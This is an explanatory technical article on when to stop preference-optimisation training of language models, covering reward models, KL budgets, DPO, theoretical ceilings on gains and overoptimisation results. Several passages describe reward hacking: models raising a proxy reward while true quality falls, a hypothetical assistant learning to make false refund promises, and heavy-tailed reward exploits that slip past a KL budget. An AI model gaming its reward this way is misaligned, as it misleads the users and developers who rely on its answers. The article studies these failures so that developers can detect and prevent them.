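# When to stop alignment fine-tuning: exit conditions and diminishing returns in preference optimisation

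## What preference optimisation does, and what it means to stop it

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model to produce answers that people, or other models used in their place, judge to be better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples to answer questions rather than just continue the text. Developers use preference optimisation to make assistants more helpful, change their tone and teach them which requests to refuse. It is often called alignment fine-tuning because much of this serves the aim of making a model behave as its developers and users intend.

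A developer can always continue preference optimisation by running more training steps or buying more judgements, so they have to decide when to stop.

### From pairs of answers to a score

The best-known form of preference optimisation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a basic three-step pipeline: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

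Each preference is a comparison in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a judge picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because it is far easier for people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book. However, a comparison shows only that the judge preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong.

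To turn comparisons into something that a computer can maximise, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score and that judges usually, but not always, pick the answer with the higher score. The standard version of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ is

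$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88 per cent.

The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their reward scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing on its own. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the amount added can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted preferences or the model that training would ideally produce. A stopping rule such as "train until the reward reaches 5" therefore doesn't set a standard of quality unless somebody has tied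 the 5 to something outside the reward model.

The reward model itself is usually a copy of the supervised model with an extra layer that puts out a single number. Its training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the reward model puts the winner one point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it puts the winner one point behind, the loss is 1.31. The score that comes out of the finished reward model is the proxy reward. It stands in for a human judgement on the huge number of answers that no human will ever read.

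### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process tends to run off towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

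Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the model in training may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The quantity in the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the starting model:

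$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the starting model gives each half the time. After training, the model gives one of them 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). An unchanged model would have a divergence of zero. The divergence becomes large when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. For example, if it always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in a hundred times, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

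KL is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one, because swapping the two models can change its value. In the 90 per cent example, the swap gives 0.51 nats. Developers cannot list every possible answer to a real prompt, so they estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging the logarithm of the ratio. That logarithm adds up over the words of an answer, so a figure per answer is not comparable with a figure per word.

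A developer may also set a divergence budget, the largest KL divergence a run is allowed to reach. Neither is universal. According to the RLHF Book, many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty because their runs were longer and their rewards, which were based on whether a solution was correct, were harder to exploit.

### Direct preference optimisation

The penalised objective has an exact best solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

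$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the starting model and tilt it towards the answers with high scores. With two answers that began at 50 per cent each and a gap of one point between their scores, the ideal model gives the better one 73 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 1, 88 per cent if $\beta$ is 0.5, and practically always if $\beta$ is 0.1.

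So $\beta$ determines where training would converge, and the number of steps determines how close a run gets. A developer who wants less optimisation can stop earlier or raise $\beta$. Either way, the point of convergence is the best trade-off as measured by the proxy reward, which is not necessarily the best model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) runs the same formula backwards. Solve it for the reward and the result is

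$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the language model directly:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

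For each pair, training widens the gap between the winner and the loser, measured against the starting model, and pushes hardest on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint is still present, but only implicitly. It enters through the reference model in the two ratios.

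During a DPO run, a developer can watch only the rewards implied by the model being trained, because there is no separate reward model whose scores could rise or level off. The developer still has to decide when to stop, and the RLHF Book warns that methods of this family remain prone to overoptimisation.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true quality falls. The RLHF Book separates it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model earns higher rewards even on new prompts, but the reward only approximates the intended task. Typical results are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, or rare words repeated because the reward model happens to score them highly.

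Detecting a fall in true quality through human preferences is slow and expensive, so researchers study it in simulations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaces the human judges with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, which labels the data used to train a second reward model, the proxy. The first model's score, the gold reward, is defined as the true quality, so the researchers can track both scores during training. A developer with a real product has no gold reward. The closest substitutes are fresh human judgements and tests kept out of training, but these are also proxies.

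### Which decision is it?

"When should we stop?" can mean at least three things in practice, and people often answer one of them with evidence about another.

Stopping can mean choosing which checkpoint of a run to keep. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Of the stopping decisions, this one leaves the most room for error, because the developer can make it after the run. If a run goes on too long, the earlier copies still exist and only computing time is lost. The developer needs only a trustworthy way to rank the copies.

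Stopping can mean deciding not to pay for another round, which is a full cycle of collecting preferences, updating the reward signal and training the model. The developer has to forecast the gain, since most of the money is spent before the gain appears. This is difficult because a new round changes the reward signal as well as the model. Lambert stresses that preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models, so a serious new round usually means collecting new comparisons. A curve that levelled off in the last round shows that more training on the old signal would add little, but it shows much less about what a new signal would add.

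Stopping can also mean deciding whether to release the current model, continue training it, change the method or discard it. Ranking checkpoints doesn't help with this decision, because the best checkpoint from a poor run may still be unfit for any customer. A model with plenty of room for improvement may also be fine to release today, if it beats what customers have now and does no damage. The developer therefore needs a standard from outside the run. Some developers write such standards down as release gates, which are tests that a finished model must pass before deployment.

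### What can trigger a stop

An exit condition is a rule, fixed before training, that specifies which measured result ends a training phase and what happens next. A stopping rule is an exit condition that applies automatically within a single run. Exit conditions differ in what they measure.

A target condition ends the phase when a measure reaches a set level. It requires a measure whose absolute level is meaningful, so the raw proxy reward is unsuitable. A marginal-gain condition ends the phase when the next gain is too small to justify the training needed to achieve it. Applying it requires estimates of how fast the measure is improving and how much improvement would justify further training, but meeting it does not show that the model is good. A limit condition ends the phase when a limit measure, which training is not meant to improve, worsens by more than a set amount. It requires measuring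 the starting model before training begins.

An invented example shows how these stopping conditions can be met at different times. A retailer trains an assistant to answer customers' messages. The target is for the assistant to settle 80 per cent of a fixed set of test conversations without handing over to staff. Another round of training costs $40,000 and each extra percentage point saves $20,000, so a round must add at least two points to pay for itself. The limit measure is the share of questions about refund rules that the assistant answers correctly, which starts at 96 per cent and must not fall below 94.

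| | Conversations settled | Refund questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62% | 96% |
| After round 1 | 72% | 96% |
| After round 2 | 77% | 95% |
| After round 3 | 79% | 93% |

After round 3, the assistant is one point short of its target, so under the target condition the retailer should continue. The gains so far were ten, five and two points. If the next is about one, the retailer would pay $40,000 to save $20,000, so under the marginal-gain condition it should stop and keep the current model. But that model fails the limit condition because its refund accuracy has dropped below the minimum.

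A plausible explanation for these numbers is that the judges liked warm, generous answers and did not have the refund rules in front of them, so the assistant learned to promise refunds that the shop does not give. If so, the 79 per cent is itself too high, because some customers were satisfied with a false promise.

The retailer must now decide which checkpoint to keep, whether to run another round and whether to release the new assistant. Suppose a checkpoint saved halfway through round 3 settles 78 per cent of conversations and gets 94 per cent of refund questions right. The retailer should keep that one. Another round of the same kind looks like a waste of money, but the curve from earlier rounds is a poor guide to the value of a round in which the judges can look up the refund rules. If the assistant now in service settles 65 per cent of conversations and makes at least as many mistakes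 about refunds, replacing it may be sensible even though the new one misses the target. But the retailer would then be overruling a condition it wrote itself, and it should have decided before round 1 which condition takes priority.

If the proxy reward had also gone flat during round 3, the retailer could not have concluded that the assistant had learned what it was supposed to learn. A reward curve can flatten because the run has reached the resting point that $\beta$ allows, because the updates have become very small, or because all the answers the model now writes get about the same score, leaving little difference to train on. Any of these can happen without the answers being good. The assistant could still have a habit of promising refunds if the judges never penalised it.

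Better judges would narrow this gap but not close it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that people's preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular when the choices are complex, and have several dimensions that the reward model reduces to one number. A flat curve means that this number has stopped rising on the training prompts under one setting of the penalty.

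## Theory: why returns diminish and how far to optimise

Even if the retailer's judges never made a mistake, two things would limit how much training could improve the assistant. A model that stays close to its starting point cannot do much better than that starting point, and comparisons give information only about the answers compared. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) combines the two limits in one formula.

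Their simplified model has a large stock of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ measures how much the answers differ in quality and is not the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. Any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability $p$. If $p$ is 1, every answer suits every prompt, so a comparison made on one prompt is useful on all of them. If $p$ is small, most of what the judges teach on one prompt is useless on the next.

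The developer has $M$ comparisons of pairs from this stock, and picked the pairs without knowing the rewards. The starting model chooses blindly among the relevant answers, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained model chooses after seeing the comparisons, and its divergence from the starting model is at most $K$ nats per answer on average. Its gain in true reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

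where log is the natural logarithm. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. The ceiling holds however the developer turns the comparisons into a model, so neither a cleverer reward model nor a better optimiser can break through it.

### Why the ceiling holds

The proof treats the two terms separately. Take the divergence budget first. Let $P$ be the joint distribution of rewards, comparisons and chosen answer under the trained model, and $P_0$ the same under the starting model. They differ only in how the model chooses, so the divergence between them is at most $K$. A standard inequality from information theory then applies to any quantity $f$:

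$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

In words, a small shift in probabilities cannot raise the average of $f$ by much unless high values of $f$ were already fairly common. Now set $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the true reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. Because the starting model chooses blindly, $R$ is an ordinary normal draw under $P_0$, and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

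$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is true for every $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The square root comes from the shape of the normal distribution. An answer that is $z$ standard deviations above average has a probability of very roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$, so moving to answers of that quality takes about $z^2/2$ nats. The first nat allows a gain of $1.41\sigma$, the fifth adds $0.33\sigma$ and the tenth adds $0.23\sigma$.

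The data term comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. Nobody knows anything about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The best that any model can do is choose the best relevant answer that appeared in a comparison. Let $Z$ be that answer's lead over $\mu$, or zero if none of them beats $\mu$. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant. Since $e^{tZ}$ is no larger than 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those answers,

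$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ (Jensen's inequality permits the step from the average of $e^{tZ}$ to the average of $Z$) leaves

$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the same choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

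### Choosing a budget from the amount of data

Suppose $p=1$ and the developer has 10,000 comparisons. The data term is $\log 20{,}001$, or about 9.9 nats, and the ceiling on the gain is about $4.45\sigma$. A divergence budget of 5 nats allows a gain of at most $3.16\sigma$. Increasing the budget beyond 9.9 nats does not raise the ceiling, because the number of comparisons is then the tighter limit. Doubling the comparisons to 20,000 would raise the ceiling only to $4.60\sigma$, and collecting 100,000, at perhaps ten times the original cost, would raise it only to $4.94\sigma$.

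These figures show the shape of an upper bound. They can't be used to predict how a particular model will do, since it may fall far short of the bound and nobody has measured $p$ for a real set of prompts. With $p=0.01$, the data term for the same 10,000 comparisons would be only 5.3 nats.

How close can a model get? Aouad and colleagues answer with a construction. Take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair once, which with 10,000 comparisons means 141 answers. If the labels are correct, they reveal the full ranking. The model then draws a random handful of relevant answers and picks the one ranked highest. A budget of $K$ nats pays for a handful of about $e^K$, so at roughly 4.95 nats the handful includes all 141 and more budget is useless. When the budget and the dataset are both large, the gain approaches

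$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

The data term here is half the one in the ceiling (4.95 nats against 9.9 in the example). Between those two values, the theory does not determine whether a different way of choosing the pairs would make extra divergence worthwhile.

They advise letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. A developer who already has a budget that works, and then collects ten times as many comparisons of the same kind, can justify adding about 2.3 nats. But the warning about overoptimisation goes beyond the theorem, which shows that extra divergence stops helping, not that it starts to hurt. In the construction, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so a model that maximises it under a larger budget never gets worse on average. It can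 get worse only if the proxy reward is systematically wrong, which the formula does not account for.

### The test with trained reward models

To test the data term, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of gold rewards. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

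They then took 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each, and applied best-of-N, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any $N$. They fitted curves of the form $a+b\,f(M)$ to the results for ten dataset sizes, with four choices of $f$. The table gives the share of variation that each curve explains ($R^2$) for three of the best-of-N runs.

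| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

For the noisy runs, the researchers drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them. In these runs, $\log M$ fits about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, slightly better for the smaller proxy and slightly worse for the larger. The two are hard to separate because $\sqrt{\log M}$ only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range and is almost linear in $\log M$. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better in paired tests for the 1.7B and 4B proxies but not for the 0.6B one. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to buy more comparisons, because each doubling of the data adds the same amount if the gain follows $\log M$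 and only slightly less than the previous doubling if it follows $\sqrt{\log M}$. The fits are strong evidence against growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

The experiment provides less evidence about the divergence budget. By the usual formula, best-of-$N$ has a divergence of $\log N-(N-1)/N$, so the largest $N$ corresponds to about 8 nats, and the experiment did not cover anything beyond that. The fits also describe the best gold reward, not the budget at which it occurred, and the researchers did not estimate $p$. The fits are therefore stronger evidence for the data term than for the rule for setting $K$.

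This work also differs from a real project in several ways. The theory assumes independent Gaussian rewards. The gold scores were not quite Gaussian, since low scores had the longer tail on the four prompts that the researchers plotted, but the curve still fitted, which is mildly reassuring. The theory also assumes that the pairs are fixed before anyone knows the rewards, whereas a developer who runs several rounds collects new comparisons on the latest model's answers, and the ceiling for the old comparisons does not apply to the new ones. In the experiment, no human supplied any labels, and no language model was trained on the proxy reward. Best-of-N only picks from what the starting model already writes, and the experiment's variant only reweights the same 8,192 answers.

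### What a training run gets for its divergence

That last omission matters because training tends to be less efficient than selection. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest reward gain possible at each divergence and compared it with what common methods achieve on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, stayed well below it. A run can therefore use up its divergence budget without getting the gain that the budget allows, in which case changing the method may help more than raising the budget.

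Their limit follows in two lines from the ideal model for the penalised objective, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = r/\beta - \log Z$. Average this under $\pi^*$, average it again under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and subtract:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\Big).$$

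This result, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues present as a refutation of the square-root law, refutes it only as an exact statement about every reward. If the rewards are Gaussian, both divergences equal $K$, $\beta$ equals $\sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, and the formula gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ again. The square root also holds as an upper bound for any reward whose tails under the starting model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, as Mroueh (2024) had already proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

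A developer can use the exact formula to estimate the gain before any training, by sampling answers from the starting model, scoring them, and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$ for a range of $\beta$. The theorem allows one score for the reweighting and another for measuring the result, so the developer can reweight by the proxy reward and measure with a more trusted judge. If the trusted score stops rising at some divergence, that is a reason to set the budget there. However, a reweighting of $n$ samples cannot represent a divergence above $\log n$, so a thousand samples per prompt cover at most 6.9 nats.

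Training also makes the model produce answers that the starting model would almost never write. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the reward model's loss of accuracy on such answers as a separate source of error. Best-of-N tests mostly avoid this problem if the reward model learned from the same starting model's answers.

### Stopping on the angle between two rewards

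If the proxy reward is systematically wrong, the stopping point has to depend on how wrong it could be. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived such a rule for small decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

The argument is geometrical. We can describe the system's behaviour by a list, $\eta$, of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list is a point in a high-dimensional space. The expected reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action, so a reward function is an arrow in this space, and the expected reward rises steadily in the arrow's direction. The possible behaviours fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

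The proxy reward and the true reward are two arrows with an angle $\theta$ between them. Inside the solid, training moves straight along the proxy arrow, and the true reward rises too as long as $\theta$ is below 90 degrees. When the path hits a face, it turns and slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward fastest, and the true reward may fall in that direction. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy arrow, so the risk that the true reward falls grows with the amount of optimisation.

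Now let $\varphi$ be the angle between the current direction of travel and the proxy arrow. In the worst case the true arrow lies on the far side of the proxy arrow, at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ from the path. If that sum is more than 90 degrees, the next step might reduce the true reward. This happens exactly when $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. The developer can observe $\cos\varphi$, since it is the proxy gain per unit of distance divided by the largest possible gain per unit of distance. So the rule is to stop at the first step where

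$$\frac{J(\eta_{i+1})-J(\eta_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|r\|,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\|r\|$ is the length of the proxy arrow within the space that behaviours can reach. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below half its maximum. At 10 degrees it continues until the gain drops below 17 per cent.

The stopping rule guarantees that no true reward within angle $\theta$ of the proxy falls at any step before the stop. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also declines steadily during the run, the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path. Both guarantees depend on $\theta$ being an upper bound on the real angle. If the real angle is larger, the result can be as bad as training with no stopping rule.

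A cautious stopping rule can also lose reward by stopping too early. Karwowski and colleagues ran value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, in several kinds of artificial environment, with proxy rewards at varying distances from the true one. Without the rule, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of cases, and the rule prevented all of these falls. But stopping early also lost true reward, with average losses ranging from 10 per cent in randomly generated environments to 44 per cent in grids with a cliff edge to avoid. The median loss in the random environments was about 0.1 per cent, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss, whereas half the runs in the cliff grids lost more than 40 per cent. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any admissible true reward could fall, even though the actual one would usually have kept rising. This makes sense when a decline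 would be very harmful, but is wasteful otherwise.

For a language model, every unfinished text is a separate state, so nobody can compute $\eta$ exactly, and estimating it from samples is noisy and takes a lot of compute. The angle is just as hard to find. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind the reward model, or directly from expert judgements. Judgements of the starting model's answers might underestimate the angle, because they show how well the two rewards agree before training has changed the model.

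The rule is still useful as a pattern for exit conditions. Its threshold depends on how far the developer trusts the proxy reward, whereas an ordinary marginal-gain condition bases it on the cost of further training. Training should therefore stop earlier when the reward model is weaker. Reaching the threshold need not end the project. Karwowski and colleagues propose using the same calculation to decide when to gather more information about the true reward.

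### When a divergence budget fails

A divergence budget relies on the assumption that a large change in reward requires a large change in the model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

The proxy reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. Extreme values are then rare, but still common enough that a policy can favour them while its KL divergence stays small.

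Suppose the starting model's answers score zero on average, and the probability that an answer scores above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for large $x$. The trained model behaves like the starting model, except that it occasionally gives a very high-scoring answer. The table shows two versions of the trained model. The last column uses the Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence but penalises large increases in probability more heavily.

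| | Starting probability | Trained probability | Average proxy gain | KL divergence | Rényi divergence (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | about 10 or more | 0.15 nats | 11.5 nats |
| Answers scoring above 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 or more | 0.002 nats | 16.1 nats |

The proxy gain stays large while the KL divergence goes towards zero. In the second version, 9,999 answers in 10,000 come from the same distribution as before, so users notice no improvement. With an exponential tail, $e^{-x}$, the same manoeuvre would require about 10 nats in both rows. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with heavy tails, some model exceeds any chosen proxy reward at any chosen divergence above zero. They also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its gain goes to zero as the divergence does. This is consistent with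 the ceiling of Aouad and colleagues, which is only an upper limit on the true reward, so a run can stay within its KL budget without improving the true reward.

The proof shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow under an ordinary KL penalty, which may leave room for real improvement. They worry more about a fixed cap on divergence, because a model can then make its exploits more extreme only by using them less often or by letting the quality of its answers drop. Once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality reduces it much less than using exploits less often does. They therefore expect the true reward to end up near its starting level, but they argue this from a toy model and haven't proved it.

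Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, saw something similar in actual training. They raised a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, which preserved the order of the answers but gave the extremes far more weight. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the result with GRPO and checked it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept rising. Under Rényi penalties, the stronger model's scores usually rose and levelled off. The experiment shows what heavy tails could do, but Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy on purpose and remark that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

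Light-tailed error does not guarantee safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the true reward without bound. But the error may not be independent. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest-scoring answers would mostly be mediocre ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains why simulations show overoptimisation even though the reward models they tested look light-tailed.

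In one kind of test, the researchers plotted the scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model against a normal distribution and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how quickly a tail thins out. These scores looked light-tailed, but scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were more ambiguous for one reward model. In the other kind, they searched for text that the reward model overrates. The best example they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Nobody can search all possible texts, so a stronger method might still find text that exploits the reward model more effectively.

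These tests measure the proxy reward, but the theory is about the error in that reward. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, because extreme errors would normally show up in the total. To observe the error directly, a developer would need trusted judgements of the highest-scoring answers, from both the starting model and later checkpoints, to see whether the gap between score and judgement becomes extreme at the highest scores. Ordinary random checks would miss such a gap, because 99 in 100 answers look normal in the table's first example. Tracking a Rényi divergence alongside the KL divergence would also help, since in the same example the Rényi divergence is 11.5 nats when the KL divergence is 0.15.

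## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Theory explains why the true reward may stop increasing, or fall, while the proxy reward keeps increasing. Simulations in which a gold reward model stands in for the true reward show when this happens in an actual run.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this design in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer as the winner. The researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 to check them. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-N selection and PPO separately, and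 scored the results with the gold model.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From a hundred, it selected an answer about a tornado, and the proxy reward rose to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic, so the researchers averaged over many.

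### Two curves and their peaks

The averages followed a regular pattern. Let $d=\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model. (KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when the change is small, so $d$ is closer to an ordinary distance.) The gold reward $R$ then fits

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the earlier formulas. Gold rewards are normalised to average zero for the starting model and to have a standard deviation of 1.

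Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. They did not test the reinforcement learning curve as strictly, and it cannot be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the downturn in true reward. If the noise has half the variance of the true reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings two-thirds of a point of true reward on average, however far the optimisation goes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a certain length.

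The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad K^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so

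$$\log d^*=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1, \qquad K^*=e^{2(\alpha/\beta-1)}, \qquad R^*=\beta d^*.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.79. The peak is at $d^*=e^{1.5}$, or about 4.48, which is a divergence of about 20 nats. A run that stops at 10 nats reaches 1.71, about 95 per cent of the maximum. A run that continues to 50 nats ends at 1.54, about 14 per cent below the peak. At 148 nats the model is back to its initial quality.

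The 95 per cent does not depend on the values chosen for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Writing $d=u\,d^*$ and substituting gives

$$\frac{R_{\text{RL}}}{R^*}=u(1-\log u), \qquad \frac{R_{\text{best-of-}N}}{R^*}=u(2-u),$$

so every run that follows one of these curves loses the same share of its best result for the same relative error in stopping.

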